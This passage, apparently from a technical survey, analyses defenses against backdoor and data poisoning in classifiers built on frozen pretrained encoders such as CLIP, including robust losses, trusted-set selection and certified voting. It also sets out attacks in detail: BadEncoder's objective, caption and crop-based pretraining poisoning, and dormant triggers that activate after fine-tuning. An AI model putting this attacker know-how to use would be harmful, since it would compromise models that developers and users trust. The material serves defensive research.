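It is safer to accept a label only when all three heads agree and to send other inputs to a person. The chance that an attack succeeds undetected then falls from 50% to 12.5% in the same example. The true figure would be higher, because an attacker who fits the poison to all three encoders makes them fail together. The developer has to run every new image through three encoders and review the disagreements. If each head is 95% accurate, they could disagree on as many as 15% of ordinary images.

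## Training the head so that poisoned examples count for less

A head trained in the ordinary way can learn a visible trigger even when the encoder is sound. To counter this, the developer can change the loss, penalize large weights, delete suspect examples, or replace the single head with a voting scheme that is provably robust to poisoning. Most of these options need only stored features, so they take little compute to try.

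### Choosing the loss

Ordinary cross-entropy gives the most influence to the examples a head gets most wrong, and dirty-label poison is often among them.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained the head in DBD with *symmetric cross-entropy*, a loss developed for data with wrong labels. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the head gives to class $c$, and let $q_c$ be 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. The loss on one example is

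$$-\alpha\sum_c q_c\log p_c \;-\; \beta\sum_c p_c\log q_c,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second swaps the label and the prediction. Since $\log 0$ is infinite, the loss replaces it with a constant $-A$. For an example labelled $y$, the whole expression then simplifies to

$$-\alpha\log p_y + \beta A\,(1-p_y).$$

The example pushes up the score of its labelled class with a force of $(1-p_y)(\alpha+\beta A\,p_y)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=1$ and $A=4$, the force is 0.14 for a suspicious example with $p_y=0.01$ and 1.05 for an example with $p_y=0.5$. Under ordinary cross-entropy the forces are 0.99 and 0.5, so the suspicious example pushes about twice as hard as the other.

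The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for heads on DBD's frozen encoder.

| Training of the head | BadNets | Blended | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.20 | 12.19 | 5.87 | 9.48 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12 | 6.24 | 5.43 | 7.08 |
| Same, then tuned on the low-loss half | 4.02 | 3.70 | 1.44 | 5.87 |

Changing the loss halved the success rate of the blended attack but hardly affected that of BadNets, which was already low. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point. Tuning on the low-loss half of the training data helped against all four attacks but lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points.

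The new loss should help less when the trigger shifts the features far. The head can then fit the poisoned examples early, which raises $p_y$, and the loss gives them more weight than cross-entropy would. The high attack success rates on Zhang and colleagues' encoders suggest this could happen, but the 14 existing defenses they tested did not include symmetric cross-entropy.

A loss that discounts wrong labels doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, because the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that the full DBD procedure failed against a clean-label trigger that survives image alterations such as cropping.

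### Penalizing large weights

A penalty on the squared weights mainly affects features that few examples use. The earlier two-feature example shows why. Suppose the second feature, $v$, never varies among clean images, the attacker poisons 1% of the whole training set, and the trigger raises $v$ by 0.5. Without a penalty, the head gives $v$ a weight of 4, and the average triggered input incorrectly scores $+1$.

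With a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ on each squared weight, the weight on $v$ drops to about 0.78 and the average triggered input scores about $-0.57$, which puts it in the correct class. The weight on $u$, the feature that separates the classes, falls by less than 3%. A large weight on $u$ reduces the loss by far more than the penalty adds because every example depends on $u$, while only the poisoned 1% depend on $v$.

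Developers often divide each feature by its standard deviation before training a linear head, which can undo this protection. In the example, $v$ varies only because of the poison and has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so dividing $v$ by its standard deviation turns a trigger shift of 0.5 into a shift of 10. The same penalty then has almost no effect on the backdoor. Leaving the features on the encoder's scale, or dividing them all by the same number, is safer.

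Experiments also show that the penalty matters. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) finds that linear classifiers are most vulnerable to backdoors when they are weakly regularized, and that well-chosen settings can produce a classifier that learns the task without the backdoor. *Mithridates* (2023) treats a backdoor as a small subgroup within the training data and recommends searching over the settings that affect how a model learns outliers. Tuning even basic settings, such as the learning rate, early stopping and random changes to labels, improved resistance to backdoors.

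A developer who tunes the penalty only for clean accuracy may choose one that is too weak, since a backdoor barely affects clean accuracy. The developer can instead add a few poisoned images to a copy of the data, train heads with increasing penalties, and keep the strongest penalty that leaves accuracy acceptable. A stronger penalty also makes the head less accurate on rare but legitimate cases. If only 1% of the stop signs in the data are covered in snow, the penalty suppresses the features that identify them just as it suppresses a trigger.

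### Checking labels against neighbours

Deleting poisoned examples would solve the problem more directly. *Deep k-NN*, a 2020 defense against clean-label targeted attacks, compares each training image's label with the most common label among the $k$ training images with the closest feature vectors. It deletes the image if the two labels differ.

A feature-collision poison might be a picture of a dog whose vector lies among those of fish. If 45 of its 50 nearest neighbours are labelled "fish", the check removes it, although a person would see nothing wrong with the label "dog". The check also removes a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", provided the encoder still places it among stop signs.

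The check is least reliable when the trigger strongly affects the features. If 1,250 poisoned images form a tight cluster, the 50 nearest neighbours of each one are also poisoned and carry the same label, so all of them pass. Outvoting the cluster would take about 2,500 neighbours, half of a CIFAR-10 class, and with that many the check would also delete many clean images from small or varied classes. Correctly labelled images of the target class that carry the patch also pass if their features stay close to those of the rest of the class.

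A stronger check uses a few trusted images. Guo and colleagues start with ten per class and average their feature vectors into a *prototype* for the class. They match every training image to a prototype, under a constraint that keeps most images from being matched to the same class, and train only on images whose label agrees with the match. They also weight each of these images between $-1$ and 1, depending on how close it is to trusted images of its labelled class. A negative weight trains the network away from the image's label.

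The method combines the prototype check and the weights because each has weaknesses. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the prototype check worked only against attacks that add cover images, which contain the trigger but are correctly labelled. The weights worked only when there were no cover images or the poison rate was high. Guo and colleagues say the prototype check fails without cover images because the network fits the poisoned examples quickly when no cover images slow it down.

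The method trains the whole network, so these results don't carry over directly to a frozen encoder. A frozen encoder might improve the prototype check, because poisoned labels can't draw the features toward the wrong prototype. Testing this would require ten checked images per class and a file of stored features.

### Why standard detectors miss the poison

Zhang and colleagues ran six published detectors on a CIFAR-10 training set in which 1,250 images (2.5%) were poisoned. For each detector, they removed the images it flagged and trained a new head on a clean, frozen encoder.

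| Detector | BadNets: poison found | BadNets: clean images removed | BadNets: attack success | Blended: poison found | Blended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.21 | – | 89.12 |
| Activation clustering | 71.92 | 5.61 | 76.02 | 0.00 | 82.48 |
| Spectral signatures | 49.76 | 37.19 | 59.24 | 64.48 | 39.21 |
| ASSET | 32.16 | 1.23 | 64.68 | 22.88 | 87.10 |
| SPECTRE | 22.16 | 37.89 | 74.80 | 29.44 | 68.60 |
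| STRIP | 6.08 | 6.18 | 87.16 | 6.00 | 83.01 |
| Confusion training | 0.00 | – | 92.21 | 0.00 | 89.12 |

Activation clustering, which splits the features of each class into two groups, had the best detection rate for BadNets. It found about 900 of the 1,250 poisoned images, but attack success only fell to 76%. The remaining 350 or so made up less than 1% of the cleaned set but were enough to preserve most of the backdoor's effect. It found no poisoned images in the blended attack. Spectral signatures left more BadNets poison behind but produced a lower attack success rate, so the detection rate alone does not reliably predict attack success. It also discarded more than a third of the clean images.

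A detector that relies on clustering can fail even when a linear head can detect the trigger in the features. The head needs only one direction in which poisoned images stand out, while clustering depends on the distance between whole vectors.

Suppose the encoder gives 1,024 features that vary independently within a class, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two clean images of that class are about $\sqrt{2\times1024}\approx45$ apart. A trigger that shifts one feature by 9 standard deviations is easy for a head to learn at this poison rate, as the worked example showed, but it raises the typical distance between a poisoned and a clean image only to $\sqrt{2\times1024+9^2}\approx46$. Because the encoder is frozen, training does not increase this difference.

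Confusion training and ASSET train the model against a set of clean images so that it unlearns the real classes and retains mostly the backdoor. They then treat examples that still have a low loss as suspect. Zhang and colleagues gave each method 1,000 clean images. With only the head to adjust, the model could not unlearn enough, and many clean images also kept low losses.

Methods that rely on the model learning a backdoor first also failed. Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the examples whose loss falls fastest and trains the model to unlearn them. On the GTSRB traffic signs, none of the first 392 images it isolated were poisoned, under either the BadNets or the blended attack. Unlearning them lowered clean accuracy from about 77% to 47%, while attack success stayed at 65% for BadNets and 50% for the blended attack.

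The same assumption can fail in end-to-end training when the poison rate is low. Guo and colleagues found that Anti-Backdoor Learning caught 95% of patch-poisoned images when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the whole set, but only 2% when the attacker had poisoned 0.3%.

### Selecting a small trusted set

Zhang and colleagues therefore look for examples that are very likely to be clean instead of trying to find all the poison. They first train a head on the whole suspect set and record every image's features at several layers of the network. The selection then handles each labelled class separately:

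1. At each layer, group the images of the class by how densely their features lie together, and keep only images that belong to the largest group at every layer.
2. For each remaining image, list its nearest neighbours at each layer, and count those that appear in every list and have the same label.
3. Keep the 1% of the class with the highest counts.

A poisoned image may lie near the rest of its labelled class at one layer, but it is less likely to keep the same neighbours throughout the network. The images the method selected contained no poison in 212 of 225 settings, which covered five datasets, several attacks, and poison rates from 10% to 30% of the target class. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 target class poisoned, the method keeps 62 images from that class, and a random choice of 62 would include about 12 poisoned ones. Failures were more common on SVHN, where many pictures contain stray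 digits from neighbouring house numbers.

The selection assumes that most images in every class are clean, because otherwise the largest group may be the poisoned one. That assumption is reasonable for a CIFAR-10 class, where an attacker would need to poison thousands of images. It is much riskier for a rare class with 40 examples, especially if most came from one supplier. Small datasets also leave few images to select, since 1% of a class in STL-10 is only five to seven images.

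A few dozen images per class are too few to train a good head, so Zhang and colleagues expand the trusted set. They train a new head while deliberately giving the trusted images wrong labels. Other clean images end up with high losses because they resemble the trusted ones, so the method adds the images with the highest losses to the trusted set. At 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the set contained at most two poisoned images under each of seven attacks. At 25,000, it contained between 4 (for SIG) and 387 (for WaNet).

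The last step trains the classifier on the trusted set and gradually adds examples that the classifier already fits well. To test this step alone, Zhang and colleagues supplied a known-clean tenth of GTSRB and trained only the head. Attack success fell from 95.0% to 4.1% for BadNets and from 90.4% to 4.2% for the blended attack, while accuracy fell by about three points. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean images, reduced accuracy to about 22% when given the same share.

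How much of the suspect data to let back in is a delicate choice. In a CIFAR-10 test of the blended attack, stopping at 90% of the dataset admitted 13 poisoned images and left attack success at 5.9%. Going on to 95% admitted 88, and attack success jumped to 79.4%. Stopping at 80% admitted none but cost nearly seven points of accuracy compared with stopping at 90%. (These runs also retrained a small part of the encoder, so they don't show how a fully frozen one would behave.)

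An attacker who knows the encoder, the dataset and the selection rule can defeat the method with a strong enough trigger. Zhang and colleagues built a trigger that moves features toward those of the target class at every layer the method checks. When pixel changes were limited to 4 levels out of 255, the defense cut attack success from 83.7% to 5.7%. With the defense in place, attack success rose to 21.5% at 12 levels and 92.5% at 16 levels, where the method accepted 38 poisoned images as trusted.

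### Votes that come with a proof

The methods described so far have been tested only against particular attacks, and a new attack may get past them. A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no set of poisoned examples smaller than a certain size can change a given prediction. That size, called the *certified poisoning size*, varies by input.

The simplest version splits the training set into parts that share no examples, trains a separate head on each part, and takes a vote among the heads. An added or relabelled example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

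Suppose 100 heads vote on a photograph, with 70 votes for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for "warning". Each changed vote can move from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 such changes, "stop" still wins by 46 votes to 44. The certified poisoning size is therefore at least 24, whatever the poisoned examples contain.

*Bagging* draws the training sets at random, so they can overlap. It works in four steps:

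1. Draw $k$ examples at random from the $n$ training examples, allowing repeats.
2. Train a head on them.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 1,000.
4. Let all the heads vote on each new input.

One poisoned example can now appear in several draws, but small draws usually miss it. If the attacker has changed $r$ examples, a draw avoids all of them with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^k.$$

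Call this probability $Q$. Poison can move at most a share $1-Q$ of all votes from the leading class to another. The prediction therefore cannot change if the leading class is ahead by more than $2(1-Q)$ of all votes. The published certificate uses a tighter bound but similar reasoning.

With $n=5{,}000$ and $k=30$, a class that wins by 95% to 3% is safe against 101 poisoned examples under this simple bound. If it wins by only 45% to 25%, the number falls to 17. Larger draws usually make the heads more accurate, but they also include more poisoned examples. At $k=300$, a 95% to 3% win is safe against only 10.

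A pretrained encoder helps most here. Thirty images can be enough to train a linear head on good features, but they are far too few to train a network from scratch, so its votes end up spread across classes.

### Voting by nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no head at all. It computes the feature vector of a new input, finds the $K$ training examples with the closest vectors, and picks their most common label. If $K_a$ neighbours have the leading label $a$ and $K_b$ have the runner-up $b$, the certified poisoning size is

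$$\left\lceil\frac{K_a-K_b+\mathbb{I}(a>b)}{2}\right\rceil-1,$$

where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ rounds up and $\mathbb{I}(a>b)$, which settles ties, is 1 if $a$ has the higher class number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 80 of 100 neighbours are labelled "stop" and 15 are labelled "speed limit". A poisoned example labelled "speed limit" and placed close to the input can replace a "stop" neighbour, which reduces the lead by two. After 32 such replacements the count is 48 to 47, and "stop" still wins. The 33rd changes the prediction to "speed limit", so the certified size is 32.

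Liu and colleagues tested bagging and nearest neighbours on raw images and on features from CLIP. On STL-10, bagging reached an accuracy of 35.2% with linear classifiers on raw pixels, 55.9% with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, and 97.9% with linear probing on CLIP. The average certified poisoning size over correctly classified images was 3.7, 5.0 and 70.3 respectively, out of 5,000 training examples. (The paper's introduction gives lower averages of 1.3, 2.8 and 68.8, with the same conclusion.)

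| Method on CLIP features | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probing, accuracy | 98.5% | 95.4% | 75.1% |
| Bagging, accuracy | 97.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |
| Bagging, average certified size | 70.3 | 359.0 | 19.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, accuracy | 96.3% | 86.5% | 58.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, average certified size | 138.7 | 929.4 | 51.6 |

Bagging lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points on STL-10 but by 12 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where its guarantee covers poisoning of an average of just 0.02% of the training set. Nearest neighbours certify predictions against about twice as many poisoned examples as bagging on STL-10 and about 2.6 times as many on the other two datasets, but they are less accurate on all three.

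Many of the attacks described earlier use fewer examples than these averages. Shafahi and colleagues' targeted attack needed one poisoned image, and Turner and colleagues' repetition of BadNets on CIFAR-10 needed 75. However, Zhang and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 used 1,250 or 1,000 images, more than either method certifies on average. The certified size also varies between inputs, and it may be zero for an input near the boundary between two classes. A developer who thinks an attacker could have planted up to 50 examples can send every input with a certified size below 50 to a person.

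The calculation works on data that may already contain poison. If a prediction has a certified size of 50 and the attacker changed no more than 50 examples, training on the unknown clean data would have given the same prediction. With bagging, the calculated size has a small chance of being too large, because a finite number of heads only estimates the vote shares. Liu and colleagues set this chance at 0.1%.

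An unchanged prediction can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues' certificates were almost as large for triggered images as for clean ones, but the trigger was a 2 × 2-pixel white patch, which rarely misleads a classifier trained on clean data. A trigger that hides the object could cause an error even without poisoning, and the certificate would then guarantee only that the wrong prediction stays the same.

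### Newer certificates on frozen features

Voting works badly when each class has only a handful of examples, because there are too few to split into groups. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) is a certified defense for this case. For each class, it measures the distance from the new input's feature vector to each labelled example, drops the $K'$ smallest and $K'$ largest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

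Suppose there are five examples per class and $K'=1$. The distances from the input are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 for "stop", and 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11 for "speed limit". Dropping the smallest and largest distance in each class gives averages of 3.3 and 9.3. An attacker who can replace one example in each class does the most damage by replacing the closest "stop" example with one infinitely far away, and the farthest "speed limit" example with one at distance 0. The averages become 4.0 and 8.7, so "stop" still wins. With ordinary averages, the infinitely distant example alone would make "stop" lose.

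The method can work only if fewer than half of a class's examples are poisoned. Wang and colleagues prove that their certified size is the largest possible without further assumptions. In tests with CLIP and DINOv2 features on three image datasets, they report accuracy similar to that of standard few-shot methods and stronger guarantees than bagging, partition voting or nearest neighbours. For a developer with five or ten labelled examples per class, this is probably the best certified option.

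The other recent advance is for larger datasets. Partition voting assumes that one poisoned example is enough to change a head's vote, which is very pessimistic when each head has learned from thousands of examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many labels an attacker must alter to change each head's vote.

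If ten heads vote 8 to 2 for "stop" and ties go to "stop", the usual argument certifies three changed labels, because reversing the result takes four changed votes. If the calculation shows that changing any one head's vote takes at least 40 changed labels, the attacker needs at least 160, so the certificate rises to 159. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that ten partitions could certify up to 26.5% more label changes than 1,000 partitions, at the median over CIFAR-10 test images. Using fewer partitions also reduces the number of heads to train and gives each head more data.

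Their main results use idealized networks of infinite width, but the calculation is easy for a linear head fitted by least squares with a weight penalty. For two classes labelled $-1$ and $+1$, the score of an input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$s(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i,$$

where the numbers $a_i(x)$ depend only on the features and the penalty. Changing label $i$ moves the score by $2|a_i(x)|$. If the score is 0.8 and no single change can lower it by more than 0.06, the prediction survives at least 13 changed labels.

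This kind of certificate covers only changes to labels, so it excludes clean-label attacks but includes dirty-label backdoor attacks on a frozen encoder. These can be treated as a set of changed labels because, if every triggered stop sign in the training set kept the label "stop", the head would have no training examples linking the trigger with "speed limit". The certified number of label changes may be small for triggered inputs, because their features resemble those of the poisoned images, whose labels then strongly affect the prediction.

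All of these proofs assume that the poisoning has not affected the encoder. Liu and colleagues assume that nobody tampered with CLIP or its training data, and they do not count poisoned pretraining images toward the certified size. The partition method that Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on trains its encoder on the suspect images without their labels, as DBD does, which is safe only if the attacker changed nothing but labels. All the heads share this encoder, so a single poisoned image that alters it could change every vote.

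## When the encoder itself carries the backdoor

Every method described so far for training the head, including the voting methods with proven guarantees, relies on a sound encoder. If the encoder carries a backdoor, a developer can check every label by hand, train the head honestly and still get a backdoored classifier.

### How clean labels lead to a backdoored classifier

Suppose an attacker has altered an encoder so that any picture with a white square in one corner gets almost the same feature vector as a priority sign. A developer downloads the encoder, freezes it and trains a head on correctly labelled traffic signs, none of which has a white square. The head learns to label vectors in a certain region "priority sign", which is correct for every training image. After deployment, someone adds the white square to a picture of a stop sign. The encoder maps the picture to that region,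 and the head labels it "priority sign".

An example with two features shows this. Suppose the encoder maps priority signs to $(1, 0)$ and stop signs to $(0, 1)$, and the head uses the first feature as the score for "priority sign" and the second as the score for "stop". The head then classifies both correctly. But if the encoder maps a stop sign with a white square to $(0.95, 0.31)$, the head classifies it as a priority sign, by 0.95 to 0.31. More clean training data would not correct this, because none of it trains the head on the encoder's output for a white square.

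Here the attacker chooses the trigger shift. The shift differs between images because each starts from a different place in feature space, but it brings all the triggered images close together, at a point that any competent head assigns to the target class.

### BadEncoder's objective

*BadEncoder* describes how to produce such an encoder from a clean one. The attacker needs a set $D$ of unlabelled images and at least one *reference image* $r$ of the target class, which can come from an internet search. Let $g$ be the clean encoder, $g'$ the altered copy and $s$ the cosine similarity. Starting from $g' = g$, the attacker adjusts the weights of $g'$ to minimize

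$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(g'(T(x)),\, g'(r)\big) \;-\; \lambda_1\, s\big(g'(r),\, g(r)\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(g'(x),\, g(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls triggered images toward the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, so a head trained later will still classify it correctly. The third does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms, and both were 1 in the main experiments.

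Removing each term in turn shows what it contributes. With all three terms, the attack success rate on STL-10 was 99.73%. Without the first, it was 9.48%, about the same as with a clean encoder. Without the second, it was 59.15%, presumably because the reference image and the triggered images could move together into another class's region. Without the third, clean accuracy dropped from 76% to 50%, and attack success fell to 9.09% because the weakened classifier no longer classified the reference image correctly.

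All three similarities depend only on the encoder's weights, so the attacker can measure them before publishing the encoder. Freezing the encoder preserves them in the finished classifier. Fine-tuning might change them, and it does weaken some backdoors. In one comparison, the success rate of a BadNets backdoor in CLIP fell from 91% to 4% after a developer adapted the model to a new dataset, but on other datasets the attack still succeeded 21% to 64% of the time.

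### Results across tasks

Jia and colleagues tested encoders they had trained themselves and two public ones, Google's SimCLR encoder and OpenAI's CLIP. The trigger was a white square that covered about 10% of the image for their own encoders and 5% for the public ones. They trained an MLP head with two hidden layers on each encoder, using clean data.

| Encoder | Task | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, altered encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, altered encoder |
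|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.38 | 99.73 | 76.14 | 76.18 |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 2.79 | 98.64 | 81.84 | 82.27 |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 37.53 | 99.14 | 58.50 | 69.32 |
| Google, ImageNet | STL-10 | 10.24 | 99.99 | 95.66 | 95.68 |
| Google, ImageNet | GTSRB | 5.47 | 98.93 | 76.53 | 78.42 |
| Google, ImageNet | SVHN | 32.28 | 99.93 | 72.55 | 73.77 |
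| CLIP | STL-10 | 10.00 | 99.81 | 97.09 | 96.69 |
| CLIP | GTSRB | 5.37 | 99.33 | 82.36 | 82.14 |
| CLIP | SVHN | 20.79 | 99.99 | 70.60 | 70.27 |

These success rates include test images that already belong to the target class, so the clean encoders score about 10% on STL-10, which has ten equally sized classes. The SVHN baselines are higher because the target, the digit one, is the most common class. Even allowing for this, the altered encoders failed almost completely on triggered images, while accuracy on clean images barely changed or went up.

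The attack also works without an MLP head. CLIP's zero-shot classifier is linear in the image features, and the attack success rate against it was at least 99.8% on all three tasks, so a linear head would very probably inherit the backdoor too. The zero-shot results also show that avoiding labelled data does not protect against an altered encoder.

The attacker does not need the original pretraining data. Jia and colleagues used 10,000 pictures of food to insert a backdoor into an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate was still 93% on GTSRB, 85% on SVHN and 98% on STL-10. They used CIFAR-10 images to attack CLIP, whose pretraining data OpenAI has not released. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When each of three tasks had a different coloured square as the trigger, attacks through the same encoder had success rates of 93% on GTSRB and 100% on the other two.

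The attack can fail if the finished classifier misclassifies the reference image. Of three truck pictures from the internet, one gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the other two gave only 11.64% and 0.23% because the head did not classify them as trucks. The attacker cannot check this directly without the developer's data. However, using all three pictures together gave a success rate of 99.24%, so this is a weak obstacle in practice.

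The attacker also has to guess the developer's task. If its classes don't include the target class, the encoder should still map the triggered images close together, and the head will probably give most of them the same label, but the attacker no longer chooses which one.

BadEncoder's objective packs the features of triggered images into a tight cluster, which can sit apart from those of clean images and help a defender detect the attack. DRUPE, a later attack from *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), adds terms that spread these features out and make them resemble those of clean images.

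### When the labelled data share the trigger

Zhang and colleagues tested the case in which one dishonest supplier puts the same trigger in both the encoder and the labelled data. They took encoders backdoored with BadEncoder or DRUPE and added each encoder's trigger to the labelled data, where poisoned images made up 20% of the target class. They consider this case extreme but feasible.

BadEncoder already reaches an attack success rate of over 98% on GTSRB with clean labels, so poisoned labels can hardly raise it. They are more useful to the attacker as a fallback, because if the developer repairs the encoder but keeps the poisoned labels, the head can still learn the trigger from them, as it can with any clean frozen encoder.

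The poisoned labels should also remove BadEncoder's dependence on a well-chosen reference image. Training on them teaches the head to assign the region where triggered images land to the target class, even if it would have misclassified the reference image. A check of labels against nearest neighbours would tend to pass the poisoned images, because the encoder already places them among images of the target class.

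### Poisoning only the pretraining data

BadEncoder's attacker edits the weights. Someone who never touches the encoder can still influence it by publishing images that a web crawler will collect.

Carlini and Terzis studied this for CLIP-style training in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Such training gives an image and its caption similar vectors, so the caption works much like a label that nobody checks. To make the encoder misplace one particular picture, the attacker adds copies of it with captions that name the target class. About three poisoned pairs in a collection of 3 million (0.0001%) could be enough. A backdoor needs more poisoned pairs because it has to work on new images. The attacker puts the trigger on many different pictures and captions them all with the target class. The 50% success rate mentioned earlier took 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%).

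When an encoder is pretrained on images alone, an attacker has no captions to falsify. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) instead exploits the random cropping that methods such as SimCLR rely on. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a stop sign to be classified as "speed limit". The attacker joins it to a photograph of a speed-limit sign, side by side or one above the other, and publishes the result as one image. During pretraining, one random crop may contain mostly the stop sign and the other mostly the speed-limit sign. Because both crops come from the same image, the training loss pulls their vectors together. A head trained later on clean labels tends to give both photographs the same label.

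The attacker needs a few images of the target class, but no knowledge of the other pretraining data, the network or the loss. The attack uses no trigger, so it affects only images chosen in advance. Liu, Jia and Gong report that it worked on a large fraction of these images and that accuracy on other images stayed about the same.

*CorruptEncoder* (2022) uses the same idea to plant a backdoor. Each poisoned image shows an object of the target class and the trigger in separate parts of a background picture, so that when two crops are taken, one often contains the object and the other the trigger. With three reference images and 0.5% of the pretraining set poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

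This limits the earlier argument that an encoder trained with cropping learns to ignore a small patch. If the attacker controls what appears in the view without the patch, the encoder learns from the same training to treat the patch as a sign of the target class. BadNets had low success rates in Huang and colleagues' tests, but that attack relied on false labels, and the attacker did not arrange the images to exploit the crops. An attacker who did might succeed more often against a developer who trains an encoder on suspect images, as DBD does.

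For the largest encoders, even these small percentages imply many images: 0.5% of DINOv3's pretraining set would be about 8.4 million, and 0.01% of the collection behind SigLIP 2 would be a million. An attacker could not easily publish that many and have the crawler keep them. It's unclear whether the attack's success at that scale depends on the share of poisoned images or their absolute number. If 300 images were enough in a collection of any size, anyone could carry out the attack.

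### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

A developer who distrusts a downloaded frozen encoder might fine-tune it on clean data, hoping to remove any backdoor. Two recent attacks exploit this fine-tuning.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, build the attack in three stages:

1. Simulate the developer's fine-tuning several times on similar data, and fit a faint trigger that works on the resulting models but not on the original.
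2. Train the encoder on both the ordinary task and the trigger, so that the two depend on the same features.
3. Train it again with a penalty whenever a triggered image scores highest for the target class, until the trigger appears to have no effect. Then publish the encoder.

The trigger covers the whole image but changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. The table compares the published model with the same model after the developer fine-tunes every layer on clean data. RESISC contains aerial scenes in 45 classes, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images labelled by whether they show a tumour. All figures are percentages.

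| Encoder and task | Clean accuracy before | Attack success before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 4.73 | 7.24 | 97.37 | 54.10 |
| ResNet-50, RESISC | 2.09 | 0.01 | 92.87 | 87.05 |
| CLIP, RESISC | 2.27 | 6.11 | 95.10 | 60.41 |
| ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | 54.77 | 57.63 | 99.15 | 97.78 |
| CLIP, Camelyon17 | 39.66 | 12.90 | 99.27 | 73.30 |

The Camelyon17 figures overstate the attack's success because they count images that already belong to the target class, "no tumor". On images from another hospital, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 gave the target label to 91.94% of triggered images, but the trigger changed the label in only 71.81% of the cases where it could have.

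The attacker also needs data that look like the developer's. An attack prepared on photographs of house numbers changed the label of only 0.04% of test images when the developer fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits, even though both datasets had the same classes.

Li, Wang and colleagues claim in *Dormant Backdoor* that their attack needs no knowledge of the task. They also simulate fine-tuning, but only on ImageNet, and adjust the published weights so that the simulated update activates the trigger. When CLIP was fine-tuned on five other datasets, attack success rose from below 1% to above 99%. The default update was LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the weights of a large network.

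Li and colleagues' claim is hard to assess. Their tests used the first class of each dataset as the target, but they do not explain how an attacker who trains only on ImageNet can steer the trigger toward a class that ImageNet may not contain. It also isn't obvious why the loss meant to keep the backdoor inactive before release works, since it covers only images without the trigger.

### Does training only the head activate them?

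The published experiments on Poison-then-Hide and Dormant Backdoor do not test whether the backdoor works when a developer freezes the encoder and trains an ordinary head. An older attack of the same family does work in that setting.

Yao and colleagues published the Latent Backdoor attack in 2019. It ties the trigger to an intermediate feature vector of the target class. The published model may have no output for that class, so the trigger has no visible effect until the developer trains new final layers that include the class. Jin and colleagues report that the attack's success rate drops from 99% to 0% when the developer fine-tunes every layer. Freezing the encoder is therefore the worst choice against this attack, as it is against BadEncoder.

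The newer attacks might behave in the opposite way. Freezing the encoder leaves the trigger shift exactly as it was on release. If the third stage of Poison-then-Hide removed most of the shift toward the target class, the backdoor would stay dormant under a new head. This is plausible because the attacker suppresses the trigger while also training on clean images of the task, so an honest user's head for the same task may well resemble the attacker's.

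The low success rates before fine-tuning are weak evidence about the features, because the model could not yet do the task. In the table, its clean accuracy then is no better than guessing, which would give about 2% for 45 classes and 50% for two. A newly trained head could make the trigger work at once.

A LoRA test on the ResNet-18 gave an attack success rate of 54.98%, about the same as full fine-tuning, although LoRA updated only 2.54% of the weights. This is still far from linear probing, because LoRA updated 291,554 weights, while a linear head on that network's 512 features has 5,130 for ten classes. Most of the updated weights must have been inside the encoder. Jin and colleagues also included head-only training among the simulations used to fit one trigger, but the developer in that test again fine-tuned the whole model.

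Li and colleagues come closer to an answer with prompt tuning, after which their attack succeeded 94.14% of the time. In CLIP, prompt tuning can mean learning extra inputs to the text encoder, which changes the vectors for the class names but not the image features. That would amount to training a restricted linear head, and the result would show that new class vectors are enough to activate the backdoor. But prompt tuning can also add learned inputs to the image encoder, which changes the features. Li and colleagues do not specify which kind they used.

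A direct test would take little effort, because both teams have published their code. It would involve training a linear head on an altered encoder with a clean labelled set, then comparing results on triggered images with and without further fine-tuning. Freezing may help against these attacks, but a developer shouldn't rely on it until someone reports that result. Fine-tuning isn't generally safer, since it activates the backdoors designed for it and only sometimes removes the others.

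### Frozen networks with learned visual prompts

Visual prompting adapts a network without changing any of its weights or training a head. The developer trains a border of pixels to place around every input, and a fixed table maps the network's original classes to new ones. For example, output 1 of an ImageNet classifier might stand for "automobile".

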